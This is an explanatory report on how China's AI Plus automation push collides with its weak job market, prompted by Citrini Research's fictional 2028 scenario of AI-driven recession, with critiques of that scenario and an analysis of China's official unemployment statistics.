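# Citrini Research's automation scenario and China's employment worries

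## What did The Straits Times report in February 2026?

On 27 February 2026, the Singapore daily The Straits Times published *Xi’s AI ambitions collide with China’s fragile employment market*. The article is about a conflict between two aims of the government of Xi Jinping, China's president and the head of its ruling Communist Party. The government wants artificial intelligence (AI) and robots used throughout the economy, but it also has to find jobs for the world's largest labour force, and many young Chinese already cannot find work.

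A scare on Wall Street prompted the report. On 22 February, Citrini Research, a small US investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", co-written with Alap Shah. The Citrini note, as this report calls it, is openly fiction, written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves, have replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapses. US share prices fell in the days after publication. According to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

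Bloomberg almost certainly wrote the Straits Times article. The AI news site Ben's Bites credits Bloomberg with a piece that has the same opening sentence. The Ledger Signal's summary for finance executives, *China’s AI Push Threatens Jobs as Xi Prioritizes Automation Over Employment Stability* (2026), also cites Bloomberg as the original source. Bloomberg is an American financial news agency, which may be why an article about Chinese jobs starts with US share prices.

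### The argument

The Straits Times article opens with the humanoid robots that performed on a Chinese new year television show a few days before Citrini published its note. The reporters write that, "intended or not", the pictures of robots swinging nunchucks drew attention to Beijing's problem of balancing productivity against jobs. They say the Citrini note didn't refer to any Chinese companies, but "similar risks loom for China".

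The Straits Times then describes Xi's dilemma. China must not fall behind Washington in AI, because advanced manufacturing and military technology will depend on it, but the Party must also make sure there are enough jobs to prevent social unrest. Both are security concerns, one foreign and one domestic, and workers' welfare comes up only as a means of preventing unrest.

The reporters' outside expert is Paul Triolo, a former US official who is now a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group. His Lawfare biography says he advises technology and finance clients there on political and regulatory matters. Triolo told the reporters that Beijing knows the process could have "major societal impacts". He added that officials are already struggling with high youth unemployment, which would make another wave of displaced workers harder to handle. The second remark is more useful because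 it holds even if AI hasn't destroyed any Chinese jobs so far, as long as the job market has little room to absorb displaced workers if it starts to.

The reporters cite two government statements from January 2026. The labour ministry announced that it was drafting guidance on AI and employment, and Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry, called employment pressures from AI "inevitable". The research firm Trivium China reported in *China is torn on the AI unemployment question* (2026) that Zhang "sounded a confident note" at a press conference on 21 January, when asked about the push for AI in manufacturing. If he used the word "inevitable" on that occasion, which seems likely, it was part of a reassurance and less alarming than it sounds on its own.

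None of this has slowed China down. The Straits Times reports that the country adds more factory robots each year than all other countries combined, makes the most drone deliveries, and runs the most tests of autonomous cars. Xi shows no public hesitation either. In a televised New Year's Eve speech that Fortune (2025) called triumphant, he praised China's large AI models, its chip research, and its progress in humanoid robots and drones.

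### The gala of 16 February

The show with the robots was the Spring Festival Gala, which China Media Group, the main state broadcaster, puts on every Lunar New Year's Eve. In 2026 it ran for over four hours and had 49 segments. Linda Zhang (2026), in *Spring Festival Gala Centers High-Tech Again*, treats the show as a guide to the Party's priorities for the coming year. Technology was the main theme this time, while the army got less attention than usual and the space programme no longer appeared.

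The young companies Unitree, Galbot, Noetix and MagicLab brought humanoids. According to Reuters' *China's humanoid robots take centre stage for Lunar New Year showtime* (2026), more than a dozen Unitree machines fought with swords, poles and nunchucks close to child performers. They imitated "drunken boxing", a martial arts style full of wobbles and backward falls, and got up after falling. MagicLab's robots danced in time with human performers to a song called "We Are Made in China". Noetix had four robots in a comedy sketch. The company also built a replica of the lead actress in 30 days, according to state news agency Xinhua's *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026).

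Galbot's robot cracked walnuts, picked up broken glass, fetched items from shelves, folded clothes and put sausages on skewers. The act got less attention than the backflips, but of the four it was the closest to paid work.

State television has practical reasons for giving these firms prime time. It has used the gala for decades to present national technology, and the robotics consultant Georg Stieler told Reuters that the show stands out for "the directness of the pipeline from industrial policy to prime-time spectacle". He said companies that appear get government orders, investor attention and market access. Unitree's founder met Xi weeks after the company's robots danced at the 2025 gala, and within a year Xi met five founders of robotics startups. Fortune (2025) reported in November that the Party had also made humanoid robots one of six new growth drivers in its guidelines for the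 2026–2030 plan. The same article covered official warnings of a bubble in the industry. The companies may also have paid for their places. The US outlet California Insider, which is not a strong source for the figure, puts the price at up to 100 million yuan (about $14 million) each.

The show made some viewers worry about their jobs. The South China Morning Post, in *‘Iron rice bowl’ vs the algorithm* (2026), put the audience at roughly 677 million and collected reactions from social media. "I feel one step closer to losing my job," one person wrote. Another thought that dancers and performers would be the first to lose their work. Xinhua drew a gentler lesson from the Noetix sketch, that robots should enhance people rather than replace them. In the sketch, as Linda Zhang describes it, a grandmother scolds a grandson who never visits and says she prefers the humanoid "grandsons" that look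 after her.

The joke about the grandmother is close to the government's case for automation. China's workforce is ageing, and Reuters explains that Beijing is betting that productivity gains from machines will make up for the loss of workers. On that view, robots will do jobs that would otherwise go unfilled. The timing is difficult because the people out of work now are often young, while the shortage of workers comes gradually.

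The gala broadcast is weak evidence about jobs, though it is better evidence of what the government wants. The research firm Omdia counts only about 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, 90% of them from China. The German research institute MERICS points out that the robots in Chinese factories are mostly fixed machines with a single purpose, such as assembly or sorting, and that humanoids are a tiny part of robot production. *China's humanoid robots leap from stumbles to kung fu flips* (Ngo, 2026) cites analysts who expect the economic effect to depend on practical ability.

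### AI Plus and the bodies behind it

Marina Zhang (2026) called the gala "a prime-time industrial signal" and tied it to AI Plus, the Chinese government's programme to spread AI through the economy and society. The State Council (2025), in effect China's cabinet, drew up the programme on 21 August 2025 and published it five days later. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation.

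The name echoes "Internet Plus", a programme from about ten years earlier. The policy newsletter Geopolitechs explains the difference with a takeaway meal. Internet Plus changed how people ordered the food but not the food itself. AI Plus goes further because AI can apply knowledge as well as pass on information, and the planners expect it to change how organisations work and what they make. This matters a good deal for employment because a system that does part of the work itself may need fewer people, whereas an ordering app still needs a cook and a courier.

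Under the programme, the penetration rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents" is meant to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). China is meant to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035.

The passage that sets these targets gives no denominator, so 70% could refer to people, households, firms or devices. "Intelligent terminals" is also a broad category. The list in Huanqiu's *重磅发布!事关深入实施"人工智能+"行动*, a Chinese news report on the programme, includes connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home equipment and wearables. A family that buys a new phone might bring China closer to the target without affecting anyone's job, so it would be a mistake to read the targets as a plan to automate 70% or 90% of work.

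The targets do put pressure on local officials. In December 2025, Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) set a faster timetable for the city, with over 70% by 2026 and over 80% by 2027. Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) gives a national figure from October 2026, an AI adoption rate above 80% "across key industries". That figure can't show whether China has met its national target, because it covers selected industries and the target is for devices and agents.

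The programme addressed employment from the start. In the translation by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the State Council lists "new job openings" among the expected benefits. The council also called for employment risk assessments, which check how an AI application would affect jobs, according to Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*. The government's plan therefore already contained the conflict six months before the Straits Times article described it.

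The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, where Zhang Yunming is a vice minister, wants AI in factories, while the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security (the labour ministry) has to deal with the people who lose their jobs. The labour ministry also identifies new occupations and writes standards for them. Over five years China has added 72 occupations to its official list, including "AI trainer". The National Development and Reform Commission (the planning agency) is responsible for broad economic planning, and Transformer reports a rumour that the agency is commissioning a large study of AI and the labour market. When a policy needs several ministries to act together, the State Council's General Office can issue it, as it did with the guidelines on AI and employment in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances*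 (2026).

In the spring of 2026, Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, said in the Gulf Times article *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs* that spreading AI appeared to be "a higher policy priority than pre-emptively addressing potential job displacement". She thought this left the government room to respond later.

### From American offices to Chinese factories

The dilemma was already familiar by February 2026. The Straits Times had published a column about it by Tan Dawn Wei on 13 August 2025, under nearly the same headline. Tan (2025), in *China's AI Race Runs Headlong Into a Fragile Job Market*, began with the crowds at an AI conference in Shanghai, where touts were selling tickets at almost three times the price, and warned that the enthusiasm could worsen a job market already full of layoffs and pay cuts. Tan also expected closures and mass layoffs, regardless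 of AI, in industries with too much capacity, such as electric cars and solar panels, where Beijing was moving against cut-throat competition.

A month later, Shan Zhiguang, a researcher at a think tank affiliated with the government's planning agency, warned that China had to prevent widespread layoffs from AI or risk social unrest. Bloomberg Law's *China Must Prevent Mass Job Cuts From AI, Policy Adviser Says* (2025) also reports that Shan mentioned a "robot tax", which would move some of the companies' gains from AI to disadvantaged workers.

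The February 2026 article took from Citrini the idea of a spiral, in which lost jobs reduce spending and lead to a wider slump. It did not need Citrini for its account of China. The reporters apply the spiral to China with the word "similar" and a reference to the size of the labour force. This is the weakest step in the piece, because Citrini's note is about software that replaces well-paid American office workers. The areas where the reporters say China leads are factory robots, drones and cars, which threaten different people, in an economy where household spending makes up a smaller share.

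Other journalists who covered the same note that week reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The Irish Times' *As AI anxiety jolts Wall Street, China wonders what all the fuss* (2026), published the same day as the Straits Times article, suggested that China's economic structure and paper-based bureaucracy might cushion the shock. The South China Morning Post quoted frightened viewers but also reported a similar view from industry insiders, who pointed to the country's large public sector.

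## How does Citrini's scenario turn automation into a recession?

Citrini Research is the firm of James van Geelen, a former Los Angeles paramedic. Lichtenberg (2026) calls him the top finance writer on the newsletter platform Substack in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*. The firm dates from 2023 and built its following on early calls about AI and weight-loss drugs, according to Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026). Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor in Florida, came up with the idea for the note. He once worked as an analyst at Citadel, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*.

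Shah asked whether AI could succeed just as its backers hope and still be bad for share prices. Van Geelen's firm, Citrini Research, answered with a memo dated 30 June 2028. In the preface, the firm calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". At the end, the authors remind readers that it is still February 2026 and say they are certain that some of the scenario won't happen. They are equally certain that AI will keep improving and that human intelligence will lose some of its value.

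The firm also had a commercial interest in the subject. On 11 February, eleven days before the note, it told subscribers that investors were moving money from software into physical materials, and it recommended makers of specialised metals and chemicals. Software shares were already falling, and Citrini said they had been so expensive that "the threat of a threat" was enough to bring them down. Subscribers who took the advice stood to gain if the fear spread.

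### The displacement spiral

In the note, coding agents improve sharply in late 2025. A competent developer can then copy the core of a mid-sized business software product in a few weeks, so companies that subscribe to such software start considering building their own. One buyer gets 30% off a renewal just by mentioning that possibility.

By October 2026 this has reached ServiceNow, a real company that sells software for managing office work. ServiceNow charges for each user, so when its customers cut 15% of their staff, they also cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow then cuts 15% of its own staff and spends the savings on AI, the technology that is hurting it. Citrini argues that every firm with a large office payroll faces the same choice. Each cut makes sense for the firm making it, but together the cuts remove the firms' customers.

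In Citrini's scenario, companies keep buying AI when their sales fall, because replacing employees with AI cuts their total costs. A slump therefore makes AI more attractive. In Citrini's example, a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

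AI also changes how people shop in the scenario. From early 2027, AI agents on people's phones compare prices around the clock, and companies that relied on customers not shopping around lose income. Insurers lose the 15–20% of premiums that came from people who renewed without comparing prices. Commissions for home buyers' real estate agents fall from 2.5–3% to under 1%. The AI agents also avoid the 2–3% card fee by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. These changes fit poorly with the scenario's collapse in demand, because shoppers and shopkeepers keep the money they would have paid in fees. Citrini describes the damage to the companies but says little about what happens to the savings.

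The people who lose office jobs take worse ones. A product manager who made $180,000 a year now drives for Uber for $45,000, and so many others do the same that pay falls for existing drivers. Those who still have office jobs start saving in case they lose them too.

Citrini expects a large fall in spending because office workers, according to its note, hold half of American jobs and account for about 75% of discretionary spending, the kind people can put off. A 2% fall in office employment therefore cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. The effect is delayed because well-paid people can live on their savings for two or three quarters. In the scenario, the US is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, and new claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000 in the third quarter, the most since April 2020.

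The trouble then spreads to finance, starting with private credit, or loans from investment funds instead of banks. Private credit grew from under $1 trillion in 2015 to over $2.5 trillion in 2026, and much of it funded takeovers of software companies. The lenders assumed customers would renew their subscriptions every year. In September 2027 Zendesk, which makes customer service software, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan, and the loan's value drops to 58 cents on the dollar. Fund managers had also bought life insurers and invested policyholders' savings in such loans, so the losses reach ordinary households. Markets crash in November 2027.

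Mortgages are the last and largest link, at about $13 trillion. Unlike many borrowers in 2008, who could never have afforded their loans, the borrowers in Citrini's scenario have excellent credit records and put down 20%, but the salaries they borrowed against are gone. By June 2028 house prices have fallen 11% in a year in San Francisco and 9% in Seattle. Citrini doesn't describe a full mortgage crisis but treats it as the next danger.

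On the memo's date, US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak. If the mortgage market cracks, the authors expect the index's total fall to be close to the 57% of the 2008 crisis. Federal tax receipts are 12% below projections because the US mostly taxes work. Politicians are arguing over payments to displaced workers and a tax on AI computing.

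### Ghost GDP, with numbers

Citrini Research defines "ghost GDP" as production that statisticians count but that "never circulates through the real economy". Its example is a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan. Unlike the workers they replace, the chips don't buy lunch, clothes or holidays.

The income from automated production can't literally disappear. National accounts measure the same total as production, as income and as spending, and whoever owns the chips receives the income they generate. The idea makes more sense as a claim about who gets the income. If it moves from people who spend most of what they earn to people who spend little of it, demand falls even though total income hasn't.

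The following example and its numbers were invented for this report. Suppose a country has an income of 100 units. Workers spend 90% of what they earn, and company owners spend 30%. Automation moves 5 units from wages to profits. Workers spend 4.5 units less and owners spend 1.5 units more, so total spending falls by 5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 3 units.

Firms then react to the lost sales by moving more income from wages to profits. If they move a further k units for each unit of lost spending, the loss of 3 units leads to a second shift of 3k units, which lowers spending again, and so on. Each shift is 0.6k times the size of the one before it, and all the shifts add up to 5 / (1 − 0.6k).

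| k | Total shift from wages to profits | Total fall in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 30 |
| 1.67 or more | no limit | no limit |

Citrini describes the spiral as a loop "with no natural brake". In the example, that is true only if 0.6k reaches 1, which means firms cut payroll by about $1.67 for every dollar of sales they lose. A cut of one dollar would be enough to make up the whole loss, so a runaway spiral looks unlikely. Even at k = 1, though, the loop multiplies the first shock by 2.5.

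The economy could keep getting worse even without a runaway loop. In the note, AI improves every quarter, so a new shock comes before the last one has faded. With k at 0.5 and a new shift of 5 units each year, wages would lose another 7.1 units a year for as long as the technology kept improving. This is closer to Citrini's scenario, and it makes the pace of AI progress more important than the strength of the loop.

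The example understates the loop by holding total income at 100. In a real slump, firms that can't sell their goods produce less, so incomes shrink too. But the example also overstates the first loss of spending, because it assumes workers save only 10% of their income. The workers who lose out in Citrini's scenario are well paid, and such people save more. If they spend only 70% of their income, the first loss is 2 units instead of 3.

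### What could fill the gap

The 3 missing units are money that somebody has saved. If companies invest an extra 3 units, in data centres or anything else, total demand returns to its original level. Oddly, Citrini's scenario has AI replacing much of the office workforce with hardly any more investment than before the crisis. In the note, the big cloud companies are still spending $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres in 2027, or $600–800 billion a year. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) puts AI investment at about $650 billion, or 2% of US GDP, in February 2026.

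Exports can fill the gap too, at least for one country. But if every country automates at once, they can't all sell their surplus to each other.

A government can borrow and spend the missing 3 units, or it can tax profits and give the money to households. In the example, each unit transferred this way restores 0.6 units of spending. In Citrini's memo, labour's share of GDP falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028. At the example's spending rates, that 10-point shift would cut demand by 6% of GDP. According to the memo, the US government ran deficits of 15% of GDP during the pandemic. It has shown it can cover a gap much larger than 6%, so the scenario depends on politicians choosing not to act or failing to agree.

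Lower prices are the least dramatic remedy. As Lichtenberg points out, when AI makes goods and services cheaper, a household can buy as much as before with a smaller income. Citrini writes that an AI agent can do the work of the $180,000-a-year product manager for $200 a month. If so, the AI company receives $2,400 a year, and the remaining $177,600 goes either to the employer as profit or to customers through lower prices. Companies in the note's scenario compete fiercely, which would push much of that money towards customers.

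Falling prices don't make debts easier to repay, though. A mortgage payment stays the same when wages and prices drop, so the borrower has to pay it from a smaller income. This makes the mortgage chapter harder to dismiss than the chapters on shopping.

### The week of 23 February

The note came out on a Sunday, and investors were already nervous when US markets opened on Monday 23 February. Bloomberg Law reports that there had been AI sell-offs over the previous year, some over cheap Chinese competition and others over a possible bubble. Shares of major technology and financial companies tumbled after the note, according to the introduction to *The 2028 Chinese Intelligence Crisis* (Chen, 2026).

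Investors moved money into government bonds. Citi (2026) told clients that day that "equity jitters" had added to the demand. Yields fall when bond prices rise, and later that week the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds fell below 4% for the first time since November, as the financial newsletter Grant's reported. It was down 0.29 percentage points for the month, but three of the four weeks of February came before the note. For that reason, little can be drawn from the similarity to Citrini's story, in which the same yield drops at almost the same pace, from 4.3% to 3.2% in four months.

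Citi's strategists described two outcomes that would lead to interest rate cuts. In one, the AI bubble bursts and shareholders feel poorer. In the other, AI does "fantastically well" and the job market weakens. They thought both were unlikely for now ("still more of a tail") but would become more likely over time. An investor who feared either one would have bought bonds, so the rise in bond prices can't show that the market believed Citrini.

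Van Geelen's firm wrote in April that its hypothetical scenarios had brought it death threats, though only "semi-credible" ones.

### Citadel Securities and other critics

The best-known reply came from Frank Flight at Citadel Securities two days after the note. The trading firm belongs to Ken Griffin, who also founded Shah's former employer. Flight questioned whether a Substack post could predict two years of job losses when economists struggle to forecast job growth two months ahead.

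He started with current data, which showed that job advertisements for software engineers on Indeed were up 11% on the year before and that the share of Americans using generative AI for work every day had hardly moved. The Indeed figure is weak evidence against Citrini, although Lichtenberg presented it as a contradiction. The note dates the sharp fall in software advertisements to November and December 2026, so numbers from February can't refute it. The survey of daily use is better evidence, because widespread replacement of office workers should show up there first.

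Citadel Securities' objection about speed is stronger. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. Companies also have to reorganise their work and deal with regulators. AI may help to improve itself, but Flight argues that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption". Citrini allows about two years from the first layoffs to 10% unemployment. If the same change took ten years, people could retrain or retire and governments could react.

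Flight also thinks the cost of computing would slow automation. Replacing office work on a large scale would take far more computing power than firms use now, and the extra demand would raise its price until, at some point, a human would be cheaper. But prices were falling in 2026. Research quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) finds that the cost of any given level of AI capability falls almost as fast as output rises. Shortages of electricity and chips may reverse this, but it would be risky to count on it.

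His most technical objection is that, as a matter of accounting, if output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too, so demand can't collapse while measured output grows. This is correct, and it rules out ghost GDP in the literal sense, but not a recession. When demand falls, output falls with it and the accounts still balance. Citrini does have GDP shrinking in 2027, but it is inconsistent when it later writes of 2028 that "the output is still there", as if the recession hadn't reduced it.

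Flight finishes with what a lasting collapse of demand would take:

- much faster adoption of AI
- almost complete replacement of human labour
- no response from government budgets
- hardly any new investment
- unlimited growth in computing power

The second condition is too strict. In the worked example, a shift of 5% of national income is enough to cut demand by 3%, which would be a serious recession if nothing filled the gap. He is more convincing on government budgets and investment, because Citrini's scenario requires both to fail at the same time.

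Many economists prefer the simpler objection that technology has always created new work. Flight cites John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would shorten the working week to 15 hours. Productivity rose, but people wanted more things and kept working. Lichtenberg also cites the investor Tom Lee, who says frozen food helped to shrink farming from at least 30% of jobs to 5% or less without causing mass unemployment.

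Citrini Research had answered this argument in its note. Citrini accepts that the argument had been right for two centuries, citing cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run and so led to more tellers. It adds that "every new job, however, required a human to perform it", and expects AI to be good at the new jobs as well. The disagreement is about that expectation. It is plausible for office work, where a displaced programmer who moves into managing AI may find that AI can manage itself. It is weaker for nursing or building, and Citrini's own figures show job openings in healthcare, construction and the trades holding fairly steady. Displaced workers could then move into those jobs, though for less money.

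The authors respond to the argument that governments would step in by saying that governments would act too late. "The real villain is time," they write. Their response is a forecast about American politics, so neither side can settle the disagreement with economics.

Some of the commentary supported Citrini's scenario. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, cited the Engels' pause, a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. Robert Allen, the economic historian who named it after Friedrich Engels, told the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong that the US and Britain have been in another such pause since the early 1970s. Lichtenberg also quotes the Bank of America Institute, which found in February that "profits are gaining ground versus wages".

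This supports the first half of the scenario, in which owners get most of the gains, but counts against the second half, in which the economy spirals downward. Output kept growing through the British pause, and if Allen is right about the present one, the US has had a fifty-year pause without a spiral. A long squeeze on wages is more likely than a crash, and it would still be bad for most workers.

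### The scenario and the US economy in 2026

AI agents have improved, as in the first step of Citrini's scenario, but the first wave of layoffs, which it dates to early 2026, is harder to find. In February, Citadel Securities' *Outpacing Change* (2026) discussed a monthly report showing that US employers had added 130,000 jobs, against forecasts of 68,000. Unemployment was just under 4.3%. *Modeling Ghost GDP*, a later analysis of what automation could do to investors, puts unemployment at 4.4%.

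That doesn't rule out the scenario, because Citrini's unemployment rate doesn't rise sharply through 2026 either. Labour's share of income is a more useful sign. According to *Modeling Ghost GDP*, workers received 54.1% of US output outside farming in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. The decline matches Citrini's note, but the share had been falling for decades before AI agents existed. Citrini has it dropping ten points in four years, after a fall of eight points in the previous fifty. A new low after a long decline is not much evidence that the decline has sped up so much.

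The boom in measured output that ghost GDP assumes is also doubtful. Conversable Economist explains that AI barely shows in the national accounts because its prices fall so fast. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-Sized Hole in US GDP Statistics* finds that US GDP also misses most of the value added by Nvidia, which designs chips but has them made abroad. Epoch AI projects that counting this value would add 1.78 percentage points to US growth by late 2028. This is the reverse of Citrini's ghost GDP, since Nvidia's shareholders receive the income even though the statistics miss the output.

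These figures are from the first half of the year or are projections for later, and the note's harder tests come in the autumn. In its scenario, job openings fall below 5.5 million in October 2026, down 15% on the year, and advertisements for software, finance and consulting jobs drop sharply in the last two months of the year. If actual openings and advertisements hold up, the timetable is wrong, although the mechanism could still appear later.

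### China in the original text

The note mentions no Chinese company, as The Straits Times correctly said, but it does mention Qwen, an AI model from the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Qwen provides the "open-source agentic shopper" that sets off the change in how Americans buy things. China itself comes up once, when opponents of a tax on AI computing warn that the tax would hand China the lead.

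The scenario gives other Asian economies more attention than China. Taiwan and South Korea do well because they supply the AI boom. India suffers badly because it exports over $200 billion a year in IT services, and its programmers now compete with AI agents that cost little more than electricity. The rupee falls 18% against the dollar in four months. China makes hardware, like Taiwan and South Korea, and has many educated office workers, like India, but Citrini doesn't say whether it would do well or badly. The writer Bob Chen soon wrote a satirical Chinese version in which the country comes through unharmed.

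## How weak is China's job market?

China's surveyed urban unemployment rate, the main official jobless figure, was 5.1% in October 2026. For people aged 16 to 24 who were no longer students, it was 17.2%. The National Bureau of Statistics takes both figures from the same monthly survey. Officials who call the job market stable and economists who doubt it both rely on that survey, so its rules affect both sides' arguments.

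### Who counts as unemployed

Every month, interviewers with tablets visit households in towns and villages, according to the bureau's survey rules for 2026. They ask what each person did in the previous week. A question-and-answer page from 2018 explains how the bureau sorts the replies. Anyone aged 16 or over who worked at least one hour for pay or profit counts as employed, and so does someone on leave. To count as unemployed, a person without work must have looked for a job in the past three months and be able to start within two weeks. Everyone else is outside the labour force. The rate is:

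unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed)

The one-hour rule follows the standards of the International Labour Organization. When a jobless person stops looking for work, they are no longer counted among the unemployed or in the labour force, so the unemployment rate falls even though nobody has found a job.

About 475 million people worked in China's towns and cities at the end of 2025, according to the bureau's report on social conditions. An unemployment rate of 5.1% therefore means roughly 25 million unemployed.

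Until 2018, the main indicator covered only people who registered as unemployed. It hardly moved during the 2008–09 financial crisis, when more than 20 million migrant workers lost their jobs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China unemployment rate*. The survey now used is meant to include migrants living in a city, wherever their official residence is, but some analysts doubt that it captures them well.

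The National Bureau of Statistics switched to a completely new sample in July 2026. Under its sampling plan, *2025年劳动力调查大样本轮换抽样方案*, it now aims to interview about 340,000 households a month, three quarters of them urban. The plan allows a relative error of about 2% in the national urban unemployment rate, at 90% confidence. At a rate of 5.1%, that is 0.1 percentage points, as much as the rate usually moves in a month. Half the households stay in the sample from one month to the next, so estimates of monthly changes are somewhat more reliable than that margin suggests. The plan sets no error limit for the youth rate, which is based on far fewer people.

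### Why the youth rate changed

The youth rate used to include students who had a job or wanted one. It reached a record 21.3% in June 2023, and in August the bureau stopped publishing it. *NBS suspends release of youth unemployment rate* (Cheng, 2023) reported that the bureau's spokesman, Fu Linghui, pointed to the growing number of college students. The bureau said its labour statistics needed "further enhancement and optimization".

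The bureau resumed publishing the rate in January 2024, but no longer counted students. According to Kankanews, a Shanghai news site, the bureau's head, Kang Yi, said that nearly 62 million of the 16- to 24-year-olds in China's towns and cities were students and about 34 million were not. He argued that a student's main task is to study, and that the old rate mixed students who wanted part-time work with graduates who needed to earn a living. The bureau also added a rate for ages 25 to 29, because many Chinese people have only just left university at 24 and take a few more years to settle into a job.

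The argument is reasonable, even if the timing looked bad. But the change makes it impossible to say whether youth unemployment is better or worse than in 2023. The first new figure was 14.9%, for December 2023. Bloomberg's *China Says Youth Jobless Rate Excluding Students Was 14.9%* (2024) reported that some economists said the bureau would have to recalculate the earlier months before anyone could judge it. The series in CEIC's *China Surveyed Unemployment*, a commercial database, still starts in December 2023.

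There is no simple conversion between the old and new rates, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 young people have left education and are in the labour force, and 15 of them are jobless. Another 20 young people are students who have or want part-time work. If 10 of these students are still looking, the old method, which includes the students, gives 25 out of 120, or 20.8%, and the new method gives 15%. If only 2 are looking, the old method gives 17 out of 120, or 14.2%, which is lower than the new rate. The gap depends on how many students can't find part-time work, which changes from month to month.

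### The youth rate in 2026

| Month | Ages 16–24, without students | All ages |
|---|---|---|
| March | 16.9% | 5.4% |
| April | 16.3% | 5.2% |
| May | 15.6% | 5.1% |
| June | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| July | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| August | 18.9% | 5.3% |
| September | 18.0% | 5.2% |
| October | 17.2% | 5.1% |

The bureau published the latest available youth unemployment rate, for October, on 18 November (Eastmoney, *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据*, 2026). The youth rate in August equalled the record under the current method (Cheng, *China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*, 2026).

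The summer peak occurs because the count excludes students. A final-year student looking for work in May isn't counted, but if she graduates in June and still has no job in July, she counts as unemployed. According to Bloomberg's *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* (2026), a record 12.7 million students were due to graduate in 2026, nearly 4% more than the year before. That is equivalent to more than a third of the 34 million non-students Kang counted, although some graduates are over 24 and others go on to further study.

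The rate falls again in September as graduates start work. Xiao Ning, who runs the bureau's employment statistics, gave this explanation in China News Service's *国家统计局公布9月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026) and said the summer rise had been smaller than in 2025. But August 2026 equalled the record, so the rise must have been smaller because the rate was already higher in June than a year earlier.

The June rate is more worrying than the August peak. In 2024, youth unemployment rose from 13.2% in June to 18.8% in August, according to CEIC. In 2026, it rose from 14.9% to 18.9%. The peak hardly changed, but the June low was 1.7 points higher, which suggests that more young people are still without work when the next graduates arrive. The new sample may explain a little of the difference.

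Older workers look much safer. In October the unemployment rate was 7.3% for ages 25 to 29 and 3.9% for ages 30 to 59. When the bureau introduced its new method, it put the December 2023 rates at 6.1% and 3.9%, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. So the job market has also become harder for people in their late twenties, while the rate for the older group is the same.

When Chinese firms need fewer workers, people looking for a first job suffer most, partly because employers find it hard to dismiss staff and can stop hiring instead. The Wire China (2026), an online magazine about China's economy, reports that local officials, who want stable unemployment figures, also press large firms to avoid layoffs.

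Most of the unemployed are not young. Even if all of Kang's 34 million non-students were in the labour force, a rate of 17.2% would mean they made up fewer than 6 million of the roughly 25 million unemployed. The low rate for ages 30 to 59 also covers people in very different situations. Chinese workers talk about the "curse of 35", the age at which employers supposedly find it easy to dismiss workers and other firms become reluctant to hire them.

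### People the rates miss

The Wire China describes Deng, a 38-year-old accountant in Beijing who lost his job at a state-owned securities firm after refusing a 30% pay cut. A year and 27 interviews later, he was still looking for a job and delivering food by motorcycle, so the bureau would count him as employed. On a good day he earned 160 yuan ($24) from about 18 orders.

Deng's new work is an example of flexible employment, the official term for gig, part-time and self-employed work, which often comes with little social insurance. The Wire China puts the gig economy at 280 million workers and "nearly 40 percent of the urban workforce". By official totals, 280 million is 59% of the 475 million people working in towns and cities, and 39% of all 725 million employed people in China, so the magazine probably mistook the national share for the urban one.

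With either percentage, gig work makes the jobless rate a poor warning sign of the kind of shock Citrini describes. In the note, a product manager becomes an Uber driver. Someone in China who made the same move would spend less but still count as employed.

Rural migrants can also drop out of the urban unemployment rate by going home. China has 301 million of them, and many worked in construction, which has lost 17 million migrant workers in a decade, according to Fan (2026) in *China's economic shift may hinge on what migrant workers do next*. The survey includes villages, but the headline rate covers only towns and cities, so it no longer counts a bricklayer who returns to the family farm.

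In October the jobless rate was 4.8% for migrants from the countryside and 5.2% for people with local residence. Zhang Xiaochong (2026), in *10月失业率降到5.1%，就业大局稳住了*, took this as a sign that migrants were doing well. It could also mean that jobless migrants are going home because they can't afford to stay in the city, though there is no sign of a mass return so far. About 192.7 million migrants were working away from their home areas at the end of September, 0.4% more than a year earlier, according to China Daily's *China's job market, unemployment rate stable through first 3 quarters* (2026).

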